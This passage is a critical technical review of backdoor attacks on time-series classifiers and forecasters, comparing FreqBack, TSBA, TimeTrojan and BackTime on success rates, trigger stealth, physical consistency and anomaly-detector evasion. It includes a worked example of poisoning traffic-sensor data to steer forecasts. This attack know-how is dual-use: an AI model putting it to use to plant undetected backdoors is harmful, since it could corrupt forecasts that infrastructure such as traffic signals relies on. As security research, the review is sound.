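| FreqBack | shared | 99.3% | 0.5 |

With random labels, FreqBack's average success rate ranged from 91.1% on UWave to 99.0% on the eye recordings. Huang and colleagues put the loss in clean accuracy at less than 3%, which is true of six datasets, but the loss was 3.0 points on racket sports and 3.3 on stock prices. The clean networks were only 40% accurate on stock prices, a three-class task. Some individual networks had lower success rates than the averages. The plain convolutional network's rate was between 77% and 84% on four datasets, and the lowest rate was 73.9%, for a recurrent network on UWave.

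FreqBack's triggers also carried over better from training signals to new ones. On the epilepsy data, PGD's triggers worked on 98.3% of training signals but only 79.6% of test signals, while FreqBack's worked on 97.4% and 94.2%.

The comparison with PGD may be uneven because PGD had a hard limit on the size of its changes, while FreqBack only penalizes large ones. Huang and colleagues show plots in which FreqBack's triggers look smaller, but they don't tabulate the sizes.

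They also timed how long three attacks take to make triggers for a whole training set when the victim is a recurrent network.

| Dataset | Training signals | FreqBack | TSBA | TimeTrojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket sports | 242 | 3.5 s | 19.4 s | 7,691 s |
| Epilepsy | 220 | 12.2 s | 13.2 s | 44,233 s |
| UWave | 352 | 18.9 s | 28.2 s | 123,028 s |

On UWave, TimeTrojan takes more than 34 hours and FreqBack takes 18.9 seconds, including 6.5 seconds for the heatmap. Part of the gap comes from the implementation, since TimeTrojan processed signals one at a time on a CPU. TimeTrojan is still too slow for large datasets, and Huang and colleagues ran it on only three small ones.

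FreqBack's speed advantage over TSBA is much smaller, at one second on the epilepsy data. TSBA spends most of its time training a generator, which can then make a trigger for any new signal in a single pass. FreqBack has to search again for each signal, although this usually takes less than a tenth of a second. TSBA might well be faster overall for an attacker who needs triggers for many signals.

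### Why TSBA failed the re-test

TSBA collapses with random labels because its generator takes only the signal as input, not the label the attacker wants. Jiang and colleagues designed it for a single target label, so it didn't need that input. When each signal has its own random target label, the generator can at best push the classifier away from the correct class, and the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen label only by chance.

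The results fit this explanation closely. UWave has eight classes, so a random choice among the seven wrong ones would match the random label 14.3% of the time, and TSBA matched it 11.8% of the time. On household devices, which have seven classes, chance is 16.7% and TSBA reached 14.4%. TSBA did well with random labels only on the eye recordings, where it reached 78.5%. That dataset has two classes, so the random wrong label is always the other one.

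Huang and colleagues attribute TSBA's poor scores with random labels to the generator's lack of information when they discuss their main results, but earlier in the paper they use those scores to support their claim about mismatched frequencies. They illustrate the mismatch with a recurrent network on racket sports, where TSBA succeeded on 21.3% of signals with random labels and 91.1% with a shared label. Something other than the network's sensitivity to low frequencies must account for most of that difference.

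The re-test does show a weakness in TSBA. Even with a shared label, TSBA lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points on average, more than twice the loss in Jiang and colleagues' tests. On household devices, the plain convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 60.5% to 29.2%. The higher poisoning rate probably contributed.

### Does the heatmap explain the success?

If attacks fail because they disturb the wrong frequencies, FreqBack should become much weaker without the heatmap. Huang and colleagues tested this on seven datasets by removing the second term from the search. The average success rate was 94.7% without the heatmap and 95.3% with it. Success rose on four datasets and fell on three, never by as much as three points. Clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the heatmap. PGD averaged 82.9% on the same datasets, so the heatmap accounts for less than one point of FreqBack's lead of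 more than 12.

Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. The epilepsy test set has 55 recordings, so a difference of 0.3 points in an average over five networks is about one recording classified differently by one network.

Huang and colleagues also tested triggers confined to either low or high frequencies. Compared with no guidance, the average success rate was 0.2 points higher for low-frequency triggers and 1.0 point lower for high-frequency ones. These figures average over all five networks, so they could hide some failures. However, a 20-point drop for high-frequency triggers on the two recurrent networks would have lowered the average by eight points, and the largest drop on any dataset was four.

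The heatmap may add little because it is redundant. The first term of the search already follows the model's gradients, which are largest where the model is most sensitive, so the search might find the right frequencies without the heatmap. This could reconcile the first result with the thesis, but it doesn't explain why triggers restricted to one end of the spectrum work nearly as well. TimeTrojan's results also fit the thesis poorly. It doesn't use frequency information, yet with random labels its success rate averaged 95.1% on three datasets, against 94.5% for FreqBack, though it lost more clean accuracy.

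The plots in which FreqBack's triggers match the heatmap are weak evidence, because the second term makes them match. Training on a trigger can also create the sensitivity that the heatmap then measures. When Hammoud and Ghanem put an image trigger at the frequencies where a clean network was least sensitive, the backdoored network became much more sensitive there.

Their experiments are nevertheless the best evidence that sensitive frequencies help. They poisoned 1% of a large image dataset and compared triggers at different frequencies. The attack worked on 87.7% of images at the most sensitive frequencies, on 54% to 57% at randomly chosen ones, and at the least sensitive ones on 23% in one version and 0.3% in another. When they poisoned 2% of the data, the attack worked on 98.0% of images at the most sensitive frequencies, but one of the triggers at the least sensitive frequencies reached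 92.8%, with a more visible change to the images.

A trigger's frequency probably matters most when the attacker can alter very little data, because a network needs fewer examples to learn a trigger it is already sensitive to. FreqBack's tests poisoned half of the data, and at that rate networks may learn almost any trigger. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison at low poisoning rates, where their thesis is most likely to hold.

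The heatmap also may not measure the right property. It shows which disturbances confuse a trained model, whereas a backdoor depends on which patterns a model learns easily. On a dataset of electricity transformer readings, *FreIE* (2025) found that almost all the time-series networks it examined, including attention models, fitted low frequencies first. This is weakly consistent with the slight advantage of low-frequency triggers, but differs from the preference for middle and high frequencies that Huang and colleagues measured in their attention model. However, *FreIE* studied forecasting, and *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) points out that networks that predict numbers rely on frequencies differently from networks that classify.

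Following FreqBack's heatmap can also make a trigger easier to see, because for a recurrent network it means putting the trigger in low frequencies. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, removed low frequencies from their disturbances because people readily notice a shift in a signal's level, while fast, small oscillations look like noise. Their adversarial examples fooled classifiers about as often as those of earlier methods, with changes about 17% smaller.

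### What the attacker has to know

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who provides the model or the training service. This attacker has the training data, knows the architecture, controls every round of training, and keeps a copy of the finished model. FreqBack uses all of this access. It computes the heatmap from the victim model's loss, fits the model and the triggers to each other over the rounds of training, and finds every trigger used later by searching against the finished weights.

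This last step makes FreqBack resemble an adversarial attack, so some of its triggers might succeed without a backdoor. Unlike Meng and colleagues, Huang and colleagues report no test of their triggers on clean models, so it is unclear how much of the 95.8% is due to the backdoor.

They also did not test an attacker who only poisons a dataset that someone else trains on. Such an attacker would have to compute the heatmap and the triggers on a surrogate model, and TSBA did noticeably worse when its attacker did not control training. On images, however, Hammoud and Ghanem poisoned 1% of a small dataset with triggers designed for three other architectures, and these worked on 97% to 99% of images, compared with 99.4% for a trigger designed for the victim's own architecture. Their triggers were fixed sets of frequency values that needed no further search. Fixed triggers are also possible for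 signals, and Nguyen and colleagues use one learned pattern for all inputs in their version of FreqBack for forecasting models.

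## What a signal's smoothness and physics allow a trigger to be

A trigger that a network learns easily can still fail if someone notices it. Attackers therefore limit how large and abrupt a trigger is, and a few also check that it obeys physical law. In the formulas below, x_t is the original signal at time step t, g_t is the trigger, and T is the number of time steps in the window.

### Limits on size

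The commonest limit is a cap on amplitude, which applies to every time step:

|g_t| ≤ Δ

For TSBA, Jiang and colleagues set Δ to 10% of the window's range. For BackTime, an attack on forecasters, Lin and colleagues set it to 0.2 standard deviations of the training data. They allow 0.4 standard deviations for the target pattern, which also has to go unnoticed in the training data. The two limits on Δ are similar. For a sine wave that swings between −1 and 1, TSBA allows changes of up to 0.2 and BackTime up to 0.14.

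Both caps can be too generous. If a patient moves during an ECG and the recording jumps to three times its usual range, the range-based cap triples for the whole window, including the quiet parts. A cap based on the standard deviation ignores the time of day. Suppose a road sensor's counts have a standard deviation of 100 cars and the cap is 0.2 standard deviations, so the trigger may shift a reading by 20. That is hard to notice at rush hour, but at 3 a.m., when the sensor counts 5 cars, the cap would allow a reading of −15. *Beyond Immediate Activation* sets each channel's cap in proportion to that channel's standard deviation, so a busy road doesn't determine the limit for a quiet one, but each road's cap is still the same at 3 a.m. as at rush hour.

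Lin and colleagues first tried penalising large triggers during training, but their trigger generator kept making them larger. They suspect that forecasters learn large deviations more readily. They therefore pass the generator's raw output ĝ through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

g = Δ · tanh(ĝ)

A second measure of size is the root mean square (RMS), a kind of average over the window:

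RMS = √((1/T) Σ g_t²)

Jiang and colleagues report that TSBA's triggers had an average RMS of 2.1% of the signal's amplitude over 13 datasets, compared with 10% for the hum. The average was between 0.8% and 2.1% on seven of the eight single-channel datasets, so the other six datasets, five of which have several channels, must average about 2.9%. Jiang and colleagues measured these sizes on one type of network and only for the version of the attack in which the attacker trains the classifier.

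A trigger can have a small RMS and still be visible in one spot. The table compares three triggers in a 500-sample window. The signal has a range of 2.0, so a 10% cap allows changes of up to 0.2.

| Trigger | Largest change | RMS, as a share of the range | Largest step between neighbouring samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample spike | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Square block, 50 samples long | 0.2 | 3.2% | 0.2 |
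| Half-sine, 50 samples long | 0.2 | 2.2% | 0.013 |

The spike has by far the smallest RMS of the triggers, but on a smooth signal it would be the first thing anyone noticed. A square block at the full 10% cap that covered 4.4% of the window would have an RMS of 2.1%, the same as TSBA's average. Jiang and colleagues partly account for such concentrated changes by also reporting the RMS of the most altered 1% of points, which was between 3.9% and 7.2% on the seven datasets. A block at the cap would score 10% on this measure, so TSBA's triggers did not usually reach the cap.

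The same difficulty arises with images. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten image backdoors on four datasets and found that small patches scored well for stealth on measures of total change but poorly on the largest single change. The paper recommends against judging stealth by any one measure.

### Smooth or fluctuating

The last column of the table measures smoothness:

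s = max |g_{t+1} − g_t|

The square block jumps by 0.2 in one sample. The half-sine, g_t = 0.2 · sin(πt/50), reaches the same height but never changes by more than 0.2 · π/50, or about 0.013, between consecutive samples, which is about 16 times less.

Whether 0.013 is a small step depends on the signal that carries the trigger. The half-sine would look like a sudden hill on a slow temperature trace that normally moves by 0.001 per sample, but it would be almost invisible in a jagged signal that normally moves by 0.1. It can also depend on where in a window the trigger sits. An ECG rises and falls steeply at each beat and is nearly flat in between, so the same small ripple is easier to hide in the beat than in the pause.

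An abrupt trigger also changes the signal's spectrum. One way to measure the mismatch is to compare the strength of each frequency before and after the change:

D = Σ_k (|F_k(x + g)| − |F_k(x)|)²

Here F_k is the Fourier coefficient at frequency k. A square block raises D at high frequencies, where a smooth signal has almost no energy, while the half-sine mostly changes low frequencies. Jiang and colleagues plotted the spectra of a heartbeat and an earthquake recording with and without TSBA's trigger. Each recording's spectrum looks nearly the same in both cases, but they did not calculate the difference for whole datasets.

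Their preference for smooth triggers rests on weak evidence. TSBA's smooth-looking waveforms work, but smoothness cannot explain why the hum outperforms the spikes, because the hum is a sawtooth. The hum differs from the spikes mainly in covering the whole signal, so the comparison supports long triggers more than smooth ones.

Lin and colleagues wanted triggers that fluctuate, because real traffic and weather data contain a lot of fast fluctuation that their generator would not produce by itself. They added a term to its training loss:

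l_norm = average over channels of |Σ_t g_t|

The penalty depends on the sum of the trigger's values over its four time steps. A steady rise of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 adds up to 0.5 and is penalized. Both +0.2, −0.1, +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 add up to zero and are not penalized, although the second changes direction only once. The term therefore discourages a shift in the signal's average level but does not require fast fluctuation. This still helps an attacker, because people readily notice such shifts.

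The two approaches probably suit different ways of inserting a trigger. Jiang and colleagues add theirs to the signal, so the signal's noise remains. Lin and colleagues overwrite four readings with the last untouched reading plus the trigger. This removes the noise, so a smooth trigger would leave an oddly clean stretch in a jagged trace. They can't add the trigger to the real readings because a live attacker has to choose the trigger before those readings exist.

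The constraints on a trigger also depend on the data. *Mind the Intention*, which attacks forecasts for electricity networks, uses limits on the physical range and a smoothness penalty adopted from *BadTime*. Lin and colleagues did the reverse for traffic.

### Other channels and physical law

A waveform can be small and smooth and still be impossible. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, describe the rules that an industrial signal should obey using a standard model of a physical system:

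x_{k+1} = A·x_k + B·u_k

y_k = C·x_k + D·u_k

In these equations, x_k is the state of the plant at step k, such as the amount of water in each tank. The controller's commands to pumps and valves are u_k, and the sensor readings are y_k. A, B, C and D are tables of fixed numbers that describe the plant.

The first equation gives temporal consistency, because A and B determine how fast the state can change. The second gives spatial consistency, because several sensors observe the same state and their readings have to agree. Erba and Tippenhauer compare an attacker who alters one sensor to someone who replays old security-camera footage of a public square while anyone can look outside and see that the weather is different. They add statistical consistency, meaning that a sensor's readings should keep their usual average and spread, and even the sensor's characteristic noise.

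A water tank shows how much stricter these rules can be than a limit on smoothness. If a is the tank's floor area and Δt is the time between readings, the level h follows

h_{k+1} = h_k + (inflow − outflow) · Δt / a

Suppose the tank's floor area is 2 square metres, the pump delivers at most 10 litres per second, and the sensor reports once a second. The level can then rise by at most 5 millimetres between readings. A square trigger that raises the reading by 0.2 metres in one step would need a pump 40 times as strong. The half-sine from the table, with the same height and a length of 50 seconds, climbs by up to 12.6 millimetres per second, about two and a half times the limit. Stretching it to just over two minutes would bring it within the limit. But if the flow meters show that as much water is leaving as entering, the level should not change, and even the slower trigger is physically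 impossible unless the attacker also alters the flow readings.

Medical signals have weaker versions of the same rule. Two ECG electrodes record the same heart, so a real electrical event usually shows on both channels, and a blip on only one looks more like an equipment fault.

BackTime caps the size of its changes, but its triggers can still break temporal consistency by causing a jump where the real data resume. In the training data, it alters eleven steps in a row, four for the trigger and seven for the target pattern, and all of them must stay close to the last untouched reading. With traffic counts every five minutes, the real data resume an hour after that reading. Suppose traffic rises from 100 to 300 cars during that hour and the standard deviation is 120. The cap keeps the target pattern at or below 148, so the series jumps by at least 152 cars in one step when the real data resume.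 Erba and Tippenhauer warn of the same problem at the start and end of replayed recordings.

*Mind the Intention* found such violations when it adapted BackTime and *BadTime* to power-network data. Some of the altered data showed solar panels producing electricity at night, or wind power that did not match the wind speed. The paper's own attack starts from real recorded stretches of data and allows only small changes that respect physical limits. The paper reports almost no obvious violations for this attack, but gives no counts for any of the attacks.

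These rules restrict an attacker only if the defender checks that signals follow them. Three of the four industrial detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer tested missed signals that no working plant would produce.

### How researchers have tested stealth

Lin and colleagues argue that people are poor judges of time series. An odd sticker on a street sign is easy to notice, but few people know what normal traffic counts or brain waves look like, and reading them often takes training. The amount of data adds to the difficulty. One of their traffic datasets has 358 channels and 26,208 time steps, or about 9.4 million values, which is more than anyone is likely to plot. Even on a plot ten centimetres tall, a change of 2.1% of the range is only about two millimetres.

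Lin and colleagues therefore trained two anomaly detectors on clean data and ran them on the poisoned training set. GDN learns which channels move together and flags a channel that departs from its value predicted from the others. USAD learns to reconstruct normal windows and flags those it reconstructs badly. They scored each detector by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a random altered time step a higher anomaly score than a random unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

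Later papers repeated the test, in one case adding FCVAE, a detector that also looks at a signal's frequencies.

| Tested by | Attack and data | Detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | BackTime, five datasets | GDN | 0.527 to 0.645 |
| Lin and colleagues | BackTime, five datasets | USAD | 0.498 to 0.539 |
| *Beyond Immediate Activation* | BackTime, three traffic datasets | USAD | 0.528 to 0.575 |
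| *Beyond Immediate Activation* | its own attack, three traffic datasets | USAD | 0.495 to 0.531 |
| *Mind the Intention* | BackTime, power-network data | USAD | 0.660 |
| *Mind the Intention* | BackTime, power-network data | FCVAE | 0.728 |
| *Mind the Intention* | its own attack, power-network data | USAD | 0.504 |
| *Mind the Intention* | its own attack, power-network data | FCVAE | 0.505 |

Lin and colleagues say that the detection results are close to random guessing. This is fair for USAD, which correctly flagged no altered time steps on four of the five datasets, but less fair for GDN, which did better than USAD on every dataset and reached 0.645 on one. GDN compares channels and BackTime alters only 30% of them, so the untouched channels may have helped GDN detect the altered ones. But part of GDN's score may be unrelated to the trigger, because Lin and colleagues deliberately poison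 the moments that a clean forecaster predicts worst, and these may already look unusual. They don't report how the detectors scored the same moments before the attack.

All three papers report detection scores close to 0.5 for their own attacks, and the two later ones report that BackTime is easier to detect than theirs. Those comparisons weren't neutral, but bias probably isn't the only reason for the high scores on power-network data. Daily solar output is smooth and predictable, so a fluctuating trigger designed for traffic should stand out, particularly to a frequency-based detector.

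A score near 0.5 also depends on how the detector combines evidence across channels. If an altered channel looks 50% more suspicious than usual and the attacker has altered 30% of the channels, the average over all channels rises by only 15%, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Nguyen and colleagues say this dilution is why several defences that judge whole windows fail on forecasting data. They measured how far each window lies from its neighbours in weather data poisoned by BackTime, and found sharp differences between the altered and unaltered channels. So BackTime's changes can be detectable in individual channels even when a test on the whole window misses them.

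A trigger that evades a detector may also still be obvious to a person. Erba and Tippenhauer evaded some industrial detectors by replacing sensor readings with a constant, which they say a human would notice. None of the attack papers in the table asked people to look for triggers. Jiang and colleagues claim that human inspectors cannot detect TSBA's triggers, but their evidence is plots of a few signals and the RMS figures. A proper test would give cardiologists or traffic engineers a mix of altered and unaltered recordings and ask them to pick out the altered ones.

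The detector tests also examined only poisoned training data, where an altered stretch contains both the trigger and the target pattern. In a live attack only the trigger is present, so a detector has less to find, but an operator may be comparing the reading with other instruments then. Tajalli and colleagues found that some image attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at inference, so a measurement at one stage is a poor guide to the other.

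## Steering a multivariate forecast

Unlike a backdoored classifier, which only has to give one wrong label, a backdoored forecaster has to give a whole sequence of wrong values in the channels the attacker chose. Lin and colleagues' BackTime attack trains a forecaster to do this by inserting the trigger into its training data, followed by false future values. The method is elaborate, and much simpler triggers achieve most of the same effect.

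### Writing a trigger and a future into one series

Let t be the time step at which the false future should begin, S the set of channels under attack, g the trigger and p the target pattern. With a four-step trigger and a seven-step target pattern, the attacker makes two changes to the table of data X:

X[t−4 : t, S] ← X[t−5, S] + g

X[t : t+7, S] ← X[t−5, S] + p

A range such as t−4 : t covers the steps from t−4 to t−1. Both lines start from the last reading before the trigger.

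Suppose a road sensor counts cars every five minutes, its counts have a standard deviation of 100, and it counts 200 cars at 16:55. BackTime's caps allow the trigger to change a reading by up to 20 cars and the target pattern by up to 40. The attacker might replace the four readings from 17:00 to 17:15 with 215, 182, 220 and 184, then replace the seven from 17:20 to 17:50 with a cone, such as 200, 213, 227, 240, 227, 213 and 200. Real data resume at 17:55. A forecaster trained on many such stretches should learn to predict the cone when its input ends in a trigger.

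Once the model is in use, the attacker writes only the trigger, and must insert each false value before the real reading it replaces reaches the forecaster. For a trigger starting at 17:00, BackTime's generator therefore computes all four values from the six preceding readings, taken from 16:30 to 16:55.

This problem is harder for an attacker without a backdoor. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) perturbed the inputs of honestly trained traffic forecasters to make their forecasts worse. Whether a change makes a forecast worse depends on future traffic, which the attacker doesn't know. The researchers therefore used the forecaster's own prediction, plus a little random noise, in place of the real future values. BackTime doesn't need this substitute because its attacker has already chosen the target forecast.

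### Windows that contain part of the pattern

Training windows overlap, so 34 of them include at least one of the 11 altered steps when the forecaster reads 12 steps and predicts 12. The table sorts the windows in the road example by when their forecast begins.

| Forecast begins | Windows | Trigger steps in the input | Target steps in the output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:05 to 17:15 | 15 | 0 to 3 of 4 | 0 to 7 of 7 | 0 |
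| 17:20 | 1 | all 4 | all 7 | 1 |
| 17:25 to 17:50 | 6 | all 4 | 6 down to 1 | 6/7 down to 1/7 |
| 17:55 and 18:00 | 2 | all 4 | none | 0 |
| 18:05 to 18:50 | 10 | 3 down to 0 | none | 0 |

Only one window in 34 shows the forecaster exactly what the attacker wants it to learn. Lin and colleagues deal with the others through a weight, which they call soft identification:

β = η(c / 7) if the input contains the whole trigger, and 0 otherwise

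Here c is the number of target steps in the output. Lin and colleagues describe η as a decreasing function, which contradicts their conditions η(0) = 0 and η(1) = 1. In their experiments they use η(x) = x, which increases. They probably meant that the weight falls over time, as the window slides past the trigger and less of the target pattern remains in the output. *Beyond Immediate Activation* uses the same function and correctly describes the weight as growing with the visible share of the pattern.

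The weights in the example add up to 4, so each altered stretch counts as four full examples when the attacker tunes the trigger. The victim's forecaster doesn't use these weights and trains on all 34 windows equally. Five of those windows, with forecasts beginning between 16:55 and 17:15, have the whole target pattern in the output but an incomplete trigger, or none, in the input. Training on these five windows teaches the forecaster to predict the pattern without a complete trigger, which may be one reason poisoning can make ordinary forecasts a little worse.

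At a poisoning rate of 3%, BackTime can alter up to about a tenth of the training data in PEMS03, which holds five-minute vehicle counts from 358 highway detectors in California. The training data has about 15,700 time steps, and BackTime poisons about 470 of them in about 107 channels. Each poisoned moment alters 11 steps, so up to a third of the values in those channels are false. If the attacker spaced the moments evenly, practically every training window would contain some altered values. The actual share of windows is probably lower, because BackTime prefers badly predicted moments, which tend to come in runs with overlapping altered stretches.

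### How BackTime makes its triggers

BackTime begins by choosing which time steps to poison. Lin and colleagues trained a forecaster on clean PEMS03 data, sorted the time steps by its prediction error, and split them into ten equal groups. They then poisoned each group in turn with a deliberately weak backdoor, a small fixed zigzag followed by a cone, and trained a new forecaster each time. The attack worked best on the groups that the clean forecaster had predicted worst. One possible reason is that past values are less useful for predicting the future at those time steps, so the forecaster is less likely to ignore the trigger. BackTime therefore ranks all time steps by the error of a clean forecaster and poisons the 3% with the highest error.

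BackTime next finds which channels behave alike, on the theory that a trigger that works on one road should also work on similar roads. It applies the Fourier transform to each chosen channel's whole history and keeps the 200 lowest frequencies. In 55 days of traffic counts, roughly the length of PEMS03's training portion, these include every cycle longer than about six and a half hours, so the weekly and daily cycles stay and short-lived fluctuations drop out. A small neural network turns each channel's 200 frequencies into a list of features, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how closely the channels are related. These similarities form a graph, stored as a table A with one entry for each pair of channels. The graph is the same at all times of day because the attacker wants the trigger to work at any moment.

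The generator is a graph convolutional network, which computes each channel's output from its own data and those of related channels. *Beyond Immediate Activation* uses a simplified version that shows the structure:

ĝ = A · Xᵀ · W

X holds the six readings before the trigger for every chosen channel. W is a 6 × 4 matrix of learned weights that turns six readings into four trigger values, and A mixes these values across channels according to their similarity. A road's trigger therefore depends on recent traffic on that road and on roads with similar traffic patterns. The tanh function then keeps each value under the cap.

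The remaining problem is circular. The best trigger depends on the forecaster that will read it, but that forecaster will have trained on data containing the trigger. Lin and colleagues write this as two nested optimisations. The inner one trains a forecaster on the poisoned data in the ordinary way. The outer one looks for the triggers that bring the trained forecaster's output closest to the target pattern, using the weights β. Solving this exactly would mean training a new forecaster after every small change to a trigger, so BackTime approximates the solution with a surrogate model:

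1. Train the surrogate alone for some epochs, until it forecasts reasonably well. Without this warm-up, the generator's performance fluctuated and training had trouble converging.
2. Hold the generator fixed and train the surrogate on the poisoned data, as a victim would.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed, write fresh triggers into the data, and adjust the generator to reduce the weighted squared difference between the surrogate's forecasts and the altered future. A further term penalises triggers that shift the signal's average level.
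4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then write the final triggers into the dataset and release it.

The alternation resembles TSBA's, but BackTime's attacker does not control the victim's training or need to know which forecaster the victim uses. Lin and colleagues used FEDformer, an attention model that works partly on frequencies, as the surrogate for all their attacks.

### Results on five datasets

Lin and colleagues tested the poisoned data on three forecasters: FEDformer itself, Autoformer, which looks for stretches of a series that repeat, and TimesNet, which folds a series into a two-dimensional grid according to its main periods. The target pattern was a cone. PEMS04 and PEMS08 are traffic datasets like PEMS03. The other datasets are a weather dataset with 21 channels and ETTm1, which has seven channels of electricity-transformer readings.

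They compared BackTime with three simple ways to make a trigger:

- Random draws four values under the cap and uses them everywhere, at randomly chosen moments.
- Inverse trains a model to predict the past from the future, gives it the target pattern, and uses its output as the trigger.
- Manhattan searches the training data for the stretch most like the target pattern and uses the readings that came just before it.

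The table shows averages over the three forecasters.

| Dataset | Clean error, no attack | Clean error, BackTime | Triggered error, no attack | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 21.07 | 21.85 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 30.95 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 30.39 | 24.47 | 21.48 |
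| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 65.56 | 73.88 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, BackTime roughly halved the triggered error, while clean error rose by less than one car per reading. Across the five datasets, it reduced triggered error by 44% to 84% and had the lowest triggered error in 12 of the 15 combinations of forecaster and dataset.

Simple triggers achieved much of BackTime's reduction. The random trigger achieved three quarters of it on PEMS03 and 81% to 90% on PEMS04, the weather data and ETTm1. It did poorly only on PEMS08, with 31%. On PEMS04, Inverse tied with BackTime. Lin and colleagues write that BackTime beat every baseline on every forecaster on that dataset, but their detailed results show this only for TimesNet. On FEDformer, the random trigger had a lower triggered error than BackTime (16.67 against 25.92), even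 though BackTime's triggers were designed using a FEDformer.

BackTime's clearest advantage is on TimesNet with traffic data, where its triggered errors on the three datasets were 20.8, 25.7 and 27.6, against 26.3, 33.6 and 31.0 for the best simple trigger in each case. The comparison favours Inverse and Manhattan over BackTime because their triggers may exceed the cap. Random is at a disadvantage because it also poisons randomly chosen moments, so some of BackTime's lead over it could come from the choice of moments rather than from the graph or the generator.

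The "no attack" figures are also a flawed baseline, because they compare the target pattern with forecasts for untouched inputs, while all the other figures use triggered inputs. A trigger replaces the last four readings with values close to the reading before them, and the target pattern starts from that same reading. In the road example, a clean forecaster that saw 215, 182, 220 and 184 might well predict about 200 for the next half hour, which is close to the cone even without a backdoor. A flat forecast of 200 would miss that cone by only 17 cars on average, and could never miss any pattern under the cap by more than 40. Part of the fall in triggered error may therefore come from the false readings alone.

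This can't be the whole effect, because on PEMS03 BackTime's triggers brought TimesNet's forecasts closer to the cone and random triggers did not. But how much the backdoor itself contributes is uncertain. Giving triggered inputs to a clean forecaster, as Meng and colleagues did with brain recordings, would measure this.

The figures are also noisy. Lin and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report averages without error bars. On PEMS04, FEDformer's clean error was 28.8 after training on clean data but between 18.0 and 21.5 after training on the poisoned versions. On the weather data, BackTime's poisoning appears to cut TimesNet's clean error from 17.95 to 8.38. Poisoning should not improve clean forecasts this much, so some of the models trained on clean data probably trained badly. Gaps of two or three points between attacks may be due to chance.

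Nguyen and colleagues re-ran the attacks in 2026 to test defences, so they had little stake in which attack won. They replaced Autoformer with a newer model, SimpleTM. Without any defence, the triggered errors were:

| Dataset | Random trigger | BackTime |
|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.77 | 14.20 |
| Weather | 14.99 | 15.91 |
| ETTm1 | 1.06 | 0.81 |

BackTime did clearly better on two datasets and slightly worse on the weather data. On PEMS03, Nguyen and colleagues' forecasting version of FreqBack, which uses one optimised pattern for all inputs, reached 14.68, less than half a point behind BackTime. On that dataset, making a new trigger for each moment therefore seems to have little advantage over using a single well-chosen one. *Beyond Immediate Activation* also found that a simple method beat BackTime on PEMS03 and the weather data, but its tests delayed the target pattern, which BackTime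 was not designed for.

### Poisoning rate and target shape

Lin and colleagues found that on PEMS03, triggered error fell as the share of poisoned time steps grew, and the attack still worked at 1.5%, half the standard rate. Poisoning a larger share of channels strengthened the attack at first, then weakened it. They suggest that more poisoned data makes the backdoor easier to learn, while more channels make the relationships between them harder for the generator to capture. If they are right, an attacker does better by targeting a moderate group of roads than the whole network.

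They also tried three target shapes on PEMS03, with TimesNet as the victim model. The cone ends where it began, the upward trend ends higher, and the up-and-down pattern ends lower. The table gives the errors on triggered inputs.

| Target pattern | No attack | Random | Best simple trigger | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 28.63 | 29.30 | 26.33 (Manhattan) | 20.83 |
| Upward trend | 29.32 | 31.41 | 24.70 (Manhattan) | 21.96 |
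| Up and down | 33.09 | 33.90 | 23.14 (Inverse) | 20.96 |

BackTime's errors were similar for all three patterns, and its clean error never rose by more than 1.3 points. All three patterns rise at first, and Lin and colleagues assume that inverted patterns would give similar results. The assumption is plausible, but it matters in practice because an attacker who wants to hide a rush hour needs a pattern that stays low.

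BackTime needs the whole trigger in the input. Lin and colleagues note that a missing reading could keep the trigger from working, and real sensors sometimes drop readings. They also don't expect the method to work on models that fill gaps in a series, because those models use data from both before and after a gap.

### What a steered traffic forecast could do

Lin and colleagues motivate the attack with traffic lights, which some cities time using data-driven forecasts. They mention Google's Project Green Light as an example and argue that attackers who controlled the forecasts could cause widespread congestion. *Beyond Immediate Activation* describes a related scenario in which false predictions of congestion send drivers onto other roads, which then fill up. The experiments in both papers stop at the forecast and don't test any effect on traffic.

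With these caps, BackTime would probably be better at hiding a jam than at inventing one. In the road example, the steered forecast cannot exceed 240 cars, because the target pattern may exceed the last untouched reading by at most 40. If the real count climbed from 200 to 400 during that half hour, the forecast would miss most of the rise, and a signal plan that relied on it might give the road too little green time. A false jam would appear as a rise of at most 40 cars, which may not change any decision. The attacker could choose a larger target pattern, but it would stand out more in the training data.

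It is also unclear what a rising count would mean to a traffic controller. A sensor that counts passing cars reports higher numbers as a road gets busier, but lower ones once cars are queuing. An attacker who wants to fake a standstill might therefore need a falling count.

The effect would also be short. BackTime's target pattern lasts seven steps, or 35 minutes of traffic data, and *BadTime* reports that BackTime can attack horizons of at most 12 steps, compared with 720 for its own method. The effect might not last even 35 minutes if the system makes a new forecast every five minutes. In the training data, the start of the target pattern follows the trigger, but on a live road real counts follow it, so a forecast made after those counts arrive has an input unlike any in the poisoned training windows. The backdoor might still work, but the attack was not trained for this case.

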